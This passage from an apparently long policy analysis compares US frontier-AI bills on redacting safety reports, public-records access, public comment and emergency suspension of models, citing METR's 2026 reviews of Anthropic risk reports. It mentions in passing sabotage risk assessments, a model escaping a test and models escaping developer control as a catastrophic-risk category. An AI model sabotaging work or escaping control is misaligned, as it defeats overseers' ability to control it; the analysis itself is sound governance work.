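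These provisions can work together if Section 4(c) sets the minimum that every official receives and subsection (f) adds the full text for the Under Secretary. Section 4(c) does not limit the Under Secretary to the redacted copy. A developer might still argue that the specific rule for audits should override the general one. Courts often apply that principle when two provisions conflict, but these two need not. The July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions the redacted copies but does not address whether the Under Secretary also receives the full text.

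Even on this reading, the US Attorney General, who would have to bring a federal lawsuit, would have no direct right to the full audit and would have to get it from the Under Secretary or demand it during litigation. The Attorney General could see an IVO's full report on request, and there is no obvious reason to treat the two documents differently.

Section 5 is also unclear about whether state attorneys general would receive unredacted reports. One part lets them opt in to receive the IVO's regular and supplemental reports and does not mention redactions. Another has the developer send them a redacted copy of the regular report. The section on access to unredacted reports does not mention the states. If they received only the redacted version, they would have to rely on the developer's own description of a redaction to judge whether it was too broad.

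### Requests under public-records laws

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) normally gives an outsider another way to contest a redaction. If an agency refuses a request, the requester can sue. The agency must then justify withholding the text, and a judge can read the document in private and decide the matter afresh. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would remove this option by exempting from FOIA the assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under that section. The officials' own review procedure would then be the only formal check on a developer's redactions to an IVO report.

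The exemption has a small drafting flaw. Since 2009, FOIA has required any new statute that creates an exemption to cite paragraph 552(b)(3), but the July text cites only section 552. A requester could argue that this omission makes the exemption invalid. A court would probably still enforce it, because its meaning is plain and one Congress cannot require a later one to use specific wording.

The larger gap is that the exemption does not cover documents filed under Section 4, which include incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and the full versions of frameworks and transparency reports. The bill requires the Under Secretary to restrict incident and internal-risk reports to staff with a need to know, but it does not exempt these reports from FOIA, so a journalist could request them.

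A journalist who files a FOIA request might not get very much. FOIA already protects confidential commercial information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court read that protection broadly, to cover at least commercial information that a company customarily keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. The department would still have to defend each part it withheld. An account of how a model escaped from a test might be easier to obtain than a description of how the company trained the model.

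This would reverse California's rule, under which nobody can get an incident report through a records request. If the federal bill displaced SB 53, developers would send their incident reports to the federal government instead, and the public would gain at least the right to request them.

Developers can also legitimately complain that the exemption applies only to the federal act, which does not govern state offices. If a state attorney general received a full IVO report, that state's records law would determine whether the office had to release it. Most states protect trade secrets in some form, but a developer would have to rely on a different law in each participating state.

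### Anthropic's reports in 2026

Anthropic has let outsiders compare several of its public risk reports with private versions, which shows what a developer may withhold. It produces these reports under its own voluntary safety policy and published a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so the law's redaction rules probably do not apply to the reports. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to anything a developer says on the subject.

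METR, a Berkeley-based nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has been the main outside reader. Early in the year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might engage in sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. METR's published review also summarised the redactions, so readers could learn roughly what they concerned from a source outside the company.

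METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February risk report, describes an omission that is less visible than a redaction. The risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but gave only summaries of the results. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence. The same thing could happen under SB 53, which requires an explanation for a redaction but not for a summary.

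Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

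The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it probably did not violate SB 53, which excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. But it left out doubts that the company had expressed privately about an important threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

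Without METR, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing the difference. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for voluntarily revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. The praise depended on presuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it, which anyone who has only the public version also has to presume.

### The November assessment

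The most heavily redacted document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

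Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had negotiated in advance the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

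The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same evidence. The public can read METR's judgment and its description of the gaps, but cannot repeat the analysis.

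On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on December 4 that it could not provide the report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

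Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for withholding commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a parliamentary committee.

Anthropic's stated reason would probably fit the trade-secret ground in every US measure that lists one, but the measures differ on whether an official could check it. SB 53 would not give the state a copy. If METR had written the report as a licensed IVO under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have received the full version and could have decided that Anthropic had redacted too much.

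### Whether developers should judge their own secrecy

Some safety evidence is dangerous to publish, so withholding it protects the public as well as the developer. A report that explained which prompts got past a model's safeguards and what biological advice the model then gave could help someone repeat the attack. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

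Redacting trade secrets is harder to justify, because it also protects profits. But a method that greatly speeds up AI research might help a careless company as much as a careful one, so Anthropic's concern about accelerating other developers could be about safety as well as profit. Byrne wrote instead that this reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Outsiders have little basis for deciding which motive mattered more without seeing the redacted evidence.

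Confidentiality can also improve an evaluation. METR saw extensive internal data because Anthropic could control what became public, and a company that expected to lose that control might show its evaluators less. This concern is weaker where a law compels access, as the FRONTIER Act would for IVOs, but staff may still write more candidly if they do not expect competitors to read what they write.

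None of this justifies leaving the final decision to the developer. A company has an incentive to call a bad test result a trade secret, and readers cannot tell whether a redaction was made in good faith. The danger of publishing the full text is also no reason to withhold it from all officials. Giving them copies creates some risk of leaks or theft, but they could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as the bills already allow auditors to do.

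SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the full text, which was a sensible minimum. The FRONTIER Act improves on this by adding a review with a deadline, but the review should also cover frameworks and transparency reports. The bill could also let members of the public request a review. To keep the number of reviews manageable, the Under Secretary could review each redaction once and publish a short decision.

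The measures also don't account for changes in the need for a redaction. A training method may lose most of its commercial value within two years, although instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous will still be dangerous in ten. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a developer to keep redacted text for five years, but not to reconsider the redaction during that time. Under SB 53, the developer may then destroy the only full copy, even if no one outside the company has read it.

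## Where the public may comment

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require a developer's transparency report to include a way to contact the developer, so a reader who spots a mistake in a published risk assessment can write to the company. But the developer does not have to reply, and no official has to consider the objection.

SB 1047, SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act provide for public comment on some general rules, but none has a comment period or public hearing for a safety finding about a single model. Each also has private channels for certain people to report a danger. The table covers each measure, and entries marked "none known" or "uncertain" are tentative.

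| Measure | General rules open to comment | Comment on a finding about one model | Other ways to reach officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yearly rules on computing thresholds and audits | None | Whistleblower complaints |
| SB 53 | Rules recognising federal incident-reporting standards | None | Incident and whistleblower reports; feedback on definitions |
| RAISE Act | Any rules the new state office writes | None known | Incident reports |
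| Illinois SB 315 | Any rules state agencies write | None known | Incident and whistleblower reports |
| June 2026 federal draft | Commerce Department rules | None known | Incident and whistleblower reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Every regulation under the Act | None | Incident reports; probably statements to expert panels |
| Romney bill (lapsed) | Any Commerce Department regulations | None known | None known |
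| S. 2938 | Any Energy Department regulations | None known | None known |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Any regulations of the new agency | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 2023 licensing framework and the 2026 outlines | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Rules under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the public the largest formal role in writing general rules. The text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls for three sets of rules within 180 days, covering frontier AI frameworks, IVO licensing, and when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties. All three would go through notice and comment, as would every other regulation under the bill.

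The third set would determine how often the public hears about a model. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it makes a "substantial modification", such as releasing a model's weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. A company might ask the Under Secretary to count only changes that raise a model's scores on dangerous tasks. A security researcher might reply that giving an old model new tools can be dangerous even if its scores stay the same. The Under Secretary would have to respond to each comment that was significant.

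The IVO rules would influence safety findings the most, because they would set minimum requirements for assessments. A virologist could argue that every IVO should test whether a model helps people with no laboratory training. If the Under Secretary agreed, the test would become part of every later assessment.

Six months is a short time for a new office to hire staff, draft three sets of rules, take comments and answer them. Section 553 of the APA sets no minimum comment period, but federal agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. The office might miss the deadline, as agencies often do, or claim good cause to issue the rules first and take comments afterwards. Courts have generally held that a tight statutory deadline is not good cause by itself.

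The public would also comment on the first IVO rules before any IVO had assessed a model, and could comment again only if the Under Secretary proposed a change. The bill requires a yearly review of the framework rules, but a review that changes nothing needs no comment period. Every two years the Under Secretary must also decide whether to raise the thresholds for coverage, and must publish the decision and its basis. That decision would require notice and comment only if it raised a threshold.

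Section 553 also lets anyone petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. An agency that refuses must normally give brief reasons, and a court may review the refusal. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's reasons for refusing a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Someone who thought an IVO had relied on a useless test could petition for a rule against that test. The petition could rely mainly on evidence about one model, but the Under Secretary would only have to decide whether to change the general rule.

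The July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls all this "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority", but some important choices might fall outside it. Section 8 of the bill refers to methods that the Secretary of Commerce may publish for judging whether a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but does not require the Secretary to adopt them as regulations. If the department issued them as non-binding guidance, it could skip public comment on the methods it would use to decide whether to halt a model.

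### Licences, assessments and expert panels

The public could comment on the criteria for licensing IVOs but would have no right to comment on whether a particular firm met them. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to publish or announce applications. A critic who knew that an applicant had close ties to a developer could write to the department, but the Under Secretary could grant the licence without answering.

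An IVO's assessment of a very large developer resembles notice and comment even less. By the time the developer publishes a redacted copy, the IVO has normally given its opinion of the developer's response, and the bill does not require the IVO, the developer or the Under Secretary to invite comments from readers.

The expert panels that would advise on IVO licences come closest to being an exception. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires panels of outside experts that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings, hold them in public and let interested people file statements. The FRONTIER Act does not exempt its panels, so these requirements would probably apply to them.

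An IVO could lose its licence over a model it had verified, so a researcher who had broken that model's safeguards might file a statement about the model, and the panel might discuss it in public.

This would still be a limited form of comment. The department could close a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information. The bill does not say when the Under Secretary must consult a panel, and the Under Secretary could ignore the panel's advice. Even if the researcher persuaded everyone, the IVO would lose its licence but the developer could keep selling the model.

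### California

SB 1047 would have given Californians more rules to comment on than SB 53 does. SB 1047 called for the Government Operations Agency to consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies when writing its yearly regulations on computing thresholds and audits.

The bill did not name a rulemaking procedure, but California's Administrative Procedure Act covers state regulations unless a statute exempts them. The agency would have had to take written comments for at least 45 days and hold a hearing if any interested person asked for one at least 15 days before the comment period closed. It would also have had to respond to each objection or recommendation about the proposal in its final statement of reasons.

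SB 1047 also called for yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which could include more specific requirements for developers. California law treats a general requirement as a regulation even if the agency calls it guidance, so at least some of the guidance would probably have gone through the same procedure. The state's open-meetings law would probably also have let people address the Board of Frontier Models before it voted on the regulations and guidance.

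None of these opportunities for public comment applied to decisions about a particular model. The Attorney General did not have to show a developer's compliance statement to anyone. In a lawsuit over an unreasonably risky release, outside groups could have asked the judge for permission to file a brief, but only after the Attorney General had decided to sue.

Under an earlier version of SB 1047, the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certifications and published a summary of its findings, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. Outsiders could have criticised the summary, but publication alone would not have required the division to consider their criticisms.

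SB 53 provides for very little rulemaking. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that recognise a federal incident-reporting standard, if it is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead. Californians could comment on whether the two standards were equivalent, but not on whether a company had handled a particular incident properly.

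An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to make rules about which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the final amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology to address opponents' concerns. The committee did not say that anyone objected to public comment itself. But the public lost a formal procedure in which the state would have had to answer objections, and was left with a chance to influence recommendations that the legislature may ignore.

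The California Department of Technology held its first round of public input in 2026. Any interested individual could fill in an online form until June 1, and the department planned information sessions on how to complete it. The form asked about the law's definitions of covered models and developers and left space for other input. The department warned people not to include confidential information because it might publish every response with the sender's name.

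Someone could presumably have used the extra space to complain about a particular model, but the department has no power over models and did not promise to reply to commenters.

California also took comments before it wrote SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI policy, which asked for feedback on a draft report. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, was among those that replied in April. The final report appeared in June and became the basis for SB 53. It set out general principles without endorsing any particular bill, so commenters had no say over a safety finding, even though the process was unusually open.

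### New York

New York's RAISE Act could eventually lead to more public comment than SB 53 because the state's new office can adopt any regulations it needs to carry out the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office does not appear to have proposed any yet.

People will normally have 60 days to comment after a proposed rule appears in the State Register, the weekly publication in which New York agencies announce their rules. They get another 45 days if the agency substantially revises the proposal. Unlike in California, an ordinary request does not oblige the agency to hold a hearing. Some statutes do require one, and the New York State Department of State (2026) sets out the timing for those hearings.

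The department sometimes asks for comments earlier than it has to. In February 2026 it posted draft rules for "buy now, pay later" lenders and took comments on them for ten days before the formal proposal, as PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations* reported. It could do the same for frontier AI. If the office wanted to require developers to file their frameworks, an early round would let safety researchers suggest which details to ask for before the office settled on a draft.

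Such a rule would still apply to every covered developer. If a company then filed a framework of vague promises, the public would have no right to a comment period on it. The law requires a hearing before a company is fined over a disclosure statement, but that hearing is meant to protect the company.

### Approval and testing proposals

A bill is most likely to allow public comment on individual models if it has an agency judge them, because the agency then makes a decision that people could comment on. Such a decision is usually an order rather than a rule, so outsiders would have a right to comment only if the bill or the agency's regulations gave them one.

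The main steps of the review in Romney's bill involved only the developer and the review office. The Secretary of Commerce could have added a public comment step by regulation, but 90 days would have been little time to publish results, take comments and reach a decision.

S. 2938 is less suited to public comment because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model passes. The Energy Department would make yearly recommendations to Congress on permanent oversight, but these would concern policy for the whole industry. Citizens could respond by lobbying their representatives, as they can on any subject.

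If any of these measures would have let the public comment on an individual system, it is probably the Center for AI Policy's model bill, which included permits for such systems. But it is unclear whether outsiders would have had a right to comment on a permit application, and no member of Congress introduced the draft.

Under Warner's pending bill, public comment on a general testing method would be more practical than comment on each model. The bill's 21-day minimum for NSA access is shorter than the comment periods California and New York use for rules, and a developer would be unlikely to want to describe an unreleased model in public.

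The Great American AI Act draft relied on general rules too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commerce Department could have adopted rules on matters such as what counts as a substantial modification. The director of its AI testing centre would have recommended updates to the definitions every year from 2028, much as California's Department of Technology does now.

### Private reports to officials

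Several measures let the public report critical safety incidents. In California, these reports go to the Office of Emergency Services through the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential federal channel. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* describes a similar system in New York, where reports will be exempt from public-records requests.

These channels are useful for someone who has seen a model do something dangerous, but not for someone who thinks a developer's tests were too easy, because a weak test is not an incident. The FRONTIER Act follows California in requiring officials to review developers' reports but not reports from the public. When a member of the public sends a report, nobody else can read it and add to it or correct it, and the sender has no right to an answer.

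An employee who helped assess a model may know that the published summary left out a bad result, and whistleblower channels offer a way to report it. SB 53 protects such an employee who goes to the Attorney General, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the final amendments removed contractors from the protection. An outside tester hired under contract therefore has less protection than an employee who saw the same result.

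SB 1047 went further in two ways. It counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on critical risks. It also let the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if they concluded that this would serve the public interest. Other experts could then have responded to a specific allegation about a model, although no official would have had to read their responses.

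The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections at all. The June draft had some, in a separate section.

The reports that agencies send to legislatures are a poor substitute for public comment because they would contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The emergency office summarises incidents each year. Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must also summarise employees' reports, and starting in 2028, the federal Under Secretary would send Congress a summary of incidents. A legislator could hold a hearing on one of these reports and invite witnesses, but the participants might not know which model they were discussing.

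### When a bill says nothing about comment

SB 1047, SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act neither provide for nor forbid public comment on individual findings. An agency can usually ask for public comment without specific permission from the legislature, as Newsom's working group did in 2025.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could open a public docket each time a developer posted a redacted IVO report. The office might be able to make this routine through its power to make rules on processing assessment reports. Comments could also prompt a new assessment, which the Under Secretary may order at any time to check an IVO's findings. For example, officials would have good reason to order one if several researchers reported that they could easily defeat a safeguard the IVO had approved.

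Because of the bill's need-to-know restriction, the Under Secretary could not simply post incident reports or internal-use summaries for public comment. California's emergency office faces a similar restriction on the internal-use summaries it receives.

An invitation to comment is also much weaker than a legal right. The agency chooses the questions and the deadline, and a new administration can stop inviting comments. Officials would also face much less risk in court for ignoring a voluntary comment on one model's assessment than for ignoring a serious objection to a proposed rule.

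### Whether individual findings should be open to comment

No sponsor appears to have explained why these measures omit public comment on individual findings. Trahan's summary describes the rulemaking power as narrow but does not explain why the public's role should end there. The main published objections to the FRONTIER Act, such as those from Americans for Responsible Innovation, concern who decides on a release and what happens to state law. The omission may follow from the usual American practice of taking public comment on rules but not on orders or private audits.

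Congress has departed from that practice for other dangerous products. Under federal pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency must announce an application to register a pesticide with a new active ingredient and give anyone 30 days to comment. The agency takes comments even though the application concerns one company's product and usually contains trade secrets, which the agency protects.

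A comment period before every release could delay a useful model for weeks, and a developer's competitors would have an incentive to prolong it. This is a serious problem for a permit system like Romney's, but much less of one for the FRONTIER Act, because an IVO's assessments do not hold up releases. People could comment on a January report after the developer published it in February, and the IVO could address their points in the July report.

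Secrecy is a harder problem because commenters would see only the redacted report. But they could often test the model themselves once it was public. Thousands of people may use a model in ways its evaluators never tried, and a security researcher who finds a way around a safeguard can show that the safeguard fails without reading the confidential annex. Researchers should be able to send the dangerous details privately and publish only a general description.

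Officials might also worry about the number of comments. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments, and New York's Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI has made fake comments even easier to generate. But an agency can reply once to an argument, however many comments repeat it. The Under Secretary could further reduce the work by asking for evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards and setting aside general opinions about AI.

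A short comment period on each published IVO report would be a small burden and might catch mistakes that the IVO and the developer both missed. Public comments would have more force if Trahan attached the comment provision to the corrective orders in her November revisions, because the comments would then go to an official who could require the developer to fix the problem.

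## Hearings and court review when the government stops a model

The FRONTIER Act requires a hearing on one kind of decision about an individual model: an emergency order suspending or restricting it. The hearing is required only if the developer asks for it. Other proposals would make officials go to a judge before they could stop a model. That would protect developers better and let the public see more of the case, but it could leave a dangerous model running for longer.

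### What the Secretary would have to find

Section 8 of the July text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order can be partial. For example, the Secretary could bar anonymous users or let the model run only with a particular safeguard.

The "imminent catastrophic risk" standard is looser than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition requires the Secretary to show that the risk exists now, not that a disaster is about to happen. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might meet the standard even if officials knew of no plot. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary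 meaning.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons behind it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must first apply them to the model in a technical assessment. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would receive the IVOs' assessments, but the Secretary may go ahead even if the Under Secretary objects.

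An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Unless the order says otherwise, it covers modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned copies, and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations carry up to ten years in prison.

### The calendar

The Secretary can stop a model before making the full finding by issuing a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists and no technical assessment. Normally the Secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can issue the order at once, but must explain the urgency in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

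The Supreme Court has long allowed the government to act first in emergencies and face a legal challenge later. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), it held that the city could seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards.

A developer has ten days from receiving a provisional order to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the decision, whichever comes first. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order after the decision but before the provisional order lapses.

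| What happens | When the Secretary can issue a final order | When that order ends if issued on the first possible day and not renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not apply for a hearing | From day 11 until the lapse on day 45 | Day 101 |
| Developer applies on day 10, decision on day 40 | From day 40 until the lapse on day 45 | Day 130 |
| Developer applies early, decision on day 20 | From day 20 until the lapse on day 27 | Day 110 |
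| Developer applies on time, no decision by day 45 | Never | No final order |

The last row gives the developer an important protection. If the department misses its deadline, the provisional order lapses and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. This discourages officials from stalling, but a disorganised department could lose control of a dangerous model through a scheduling failure.

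The department would have only five days between a day-40 decision and the lapse, so it would probably have to draft the final order while the hearing was still going on. Officials who have already written the order may find it harder to take the developer's evidence seriously.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. Every emergency order must state the criteria for lifting it and, if the developer could remove the danger, describe how. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

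### Who takes part in the hearing

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase. Federal contracting rules use the same standard for suspending a company from government work and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If the Secretary adopted that definition, the government could win even when the developer's evidence was somewhat stronger.

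The developer would see all the information the Secretary had relied on. The bill makes no exception for classified material, so a Secretary who acted on an intelligence report might have to choose between disclosing it and relying on something else.

The hearing's main weakness is that the Secretary reviews their own decision. A hearing officer may run the hearing, but the Secretary picks the officer. Under aviation law, by contrast, when the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a certificate in an emergency, the holder can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board.

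Only the developer can request a hearing, which excludes a hospital that relied on the suspended model and the researcher who discovered the danger. The bill does not specify whether the hearing is public or whether outsiders may submit evidence. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an interested person appear before an agency so far as the orderly conduct of business permits. An outsider could try to use that provision, but the department could easily argue that a 30-day emergency proceeding left no time.

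### What the public and Congress would learn

The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but can redact them on much the same grounds as developers can redact their own documents. The Secretary must describe and justify each redaction. A final order would include the written finding and any technical assessment, so readers would probably learn more about officials' view of a model from it than from any other document the bill makes public.

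The publication list does not include provisional orders or refusals to lift an order. The bill does not stop a developer from announcing a provisional order itself, and customers would soon notice if a popular model disappeared. But if the order covered only a model used internally, outsiders might never hear of it. They could file a Freedom of Information Act request, though agencies often take longer than 45 days to respond.

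Congress would learn of an emergency order much sooner, because the Secretary must send each one to four congressional committees within three days, with its basis and any technical assessment. If the Secretary skipped the notice to the developer, the committees also receive the written explanation. They receive an update within seven days after an order ends and a report every six months that includes the outcome of each hearing. A committee could question the Secretary in public about an order but would not have to.

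Each renewal would be a good time for the department to ask for public comment. By then people would have had up to 90 days to read the published order, and the Secretary would need fresh evidence anyway. Independent testing would be difficult while the model was suspended, but a partial restriction might leave researchers enough access to check whether a new safeguard worked.

### Review in court

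A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one, unless it claims that Section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that thought the Secretary was punishing it for criticising the president might have trouble using this exception, because its complaint would be about the motive for one order. Courts might still hear the case, because they are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

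After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which has exclusive jurisdiction. The judge must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible, but has no deadline for deciding the case. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. Either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 30 days of the judgment.

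The judge can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, courts review whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision rationally, not whether they would have made the same decision. If two respectable groups of experts disagreed about a model, the Secretary could probably side with either.

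Under these rules, the Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never issue a final one. The department would not have to publish anything, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the suspension. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days in June, so a provisional order could cover a similar suspension. Under such an order, Anthropic would have received written reasons and could have asked for a hearing, but the suspension might have ended before it got a decision.

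The bill would still restrain the administration by making Section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the president, may limit a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over any other action taken on that ground. But an administration could avoid the restriction by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and using export controls, most of which are also exempt from ordinary court review.

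In another dispute involving Anthropic, two courts reached different results over the Defense Department's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The California court later set the designation aside. On September 25, however, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's petition in a parallel case and ruled that the Secretary of Defense had acted reasonably, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The courts may have decided different legal questions, but the cases suggest why the FRONTIER Act sends every challenge to one court and why a developer might prefer a judge who owes the Secretary no deference.

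A developer can challenge an order in court, but someone who thinks the Secretary should have stopped a model probably cannot challenge the failure to act. Under Section 8, the Secretary "may" issue an order, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Even when an IVO refers a model to the Secretary as an imminent danger, the Secretary has no deadline for responding and need not publish a refusal to act.

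### Going to a judge first

California's SB 1047 would have left the first decision to a court, which the Attorney General could have asked for an injunction. California judges can grant a temporary restraining order within a day, without hearing from the defendant if the emergency is serious enough. After granting an order, they must normally hold a hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause.

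State officials would also have had a legal advantage in seeking an injunction. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a law expressly provides for injunctions and the government will probably prove a violation, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, which a developer facing a long suspension might well have been able to do.

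Anthropic's proposal would put a much heavier burden on the government by requiring it to go to federal court. The company had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The Commerce Department would have to petition the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a chemical weapon would apparently not count.

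According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The draft also requires the judge to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that it doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from not issuing an order. A sensible judge would presumably consider that anyway, but a developer's lawyers could use the omission to argue against an order.

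Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get under Anthropic's bill than under existing law. For example, a state attorney general who asks a judge to stop dangerous testing might have to base the request on a harm other than catastrophic risk.

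Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, but argues that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*) reports that Anthropic called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite it.

Anthropic defended the court route. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wanted judges to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces, and accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That seems to conflict with reports that the draft bars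 every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, though Commerce runs most export controls.

Cimino's workplace comparison, which appears in Mowshowitz's critical post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), supports a faster procedure than critics found in the draft. The government can get a restraining order against an imminently dangerous workplace without notifying the employer, and under the Occupational Safety and Health Act that order lasts at most five days. A judge can act almost as fast as an agency if the government needs to make only a preliminary showing, but not if the judge must first resolve every disputed technical question.

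Anthropic had itself described a quicker option four months earlier, in a June framework that listed several ways to give the government power over unsafe models (Anthropic, 2026). An agency might have to sue to obtain a remedy, except in an imminent emergency, when it might impose a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option was to let the agency act only on specific violations, such as an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment. The framework also called for holding equally capable models to the same standards, to prevent officials from favouring or punishing a company.

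### Proposals that leave the procedure open

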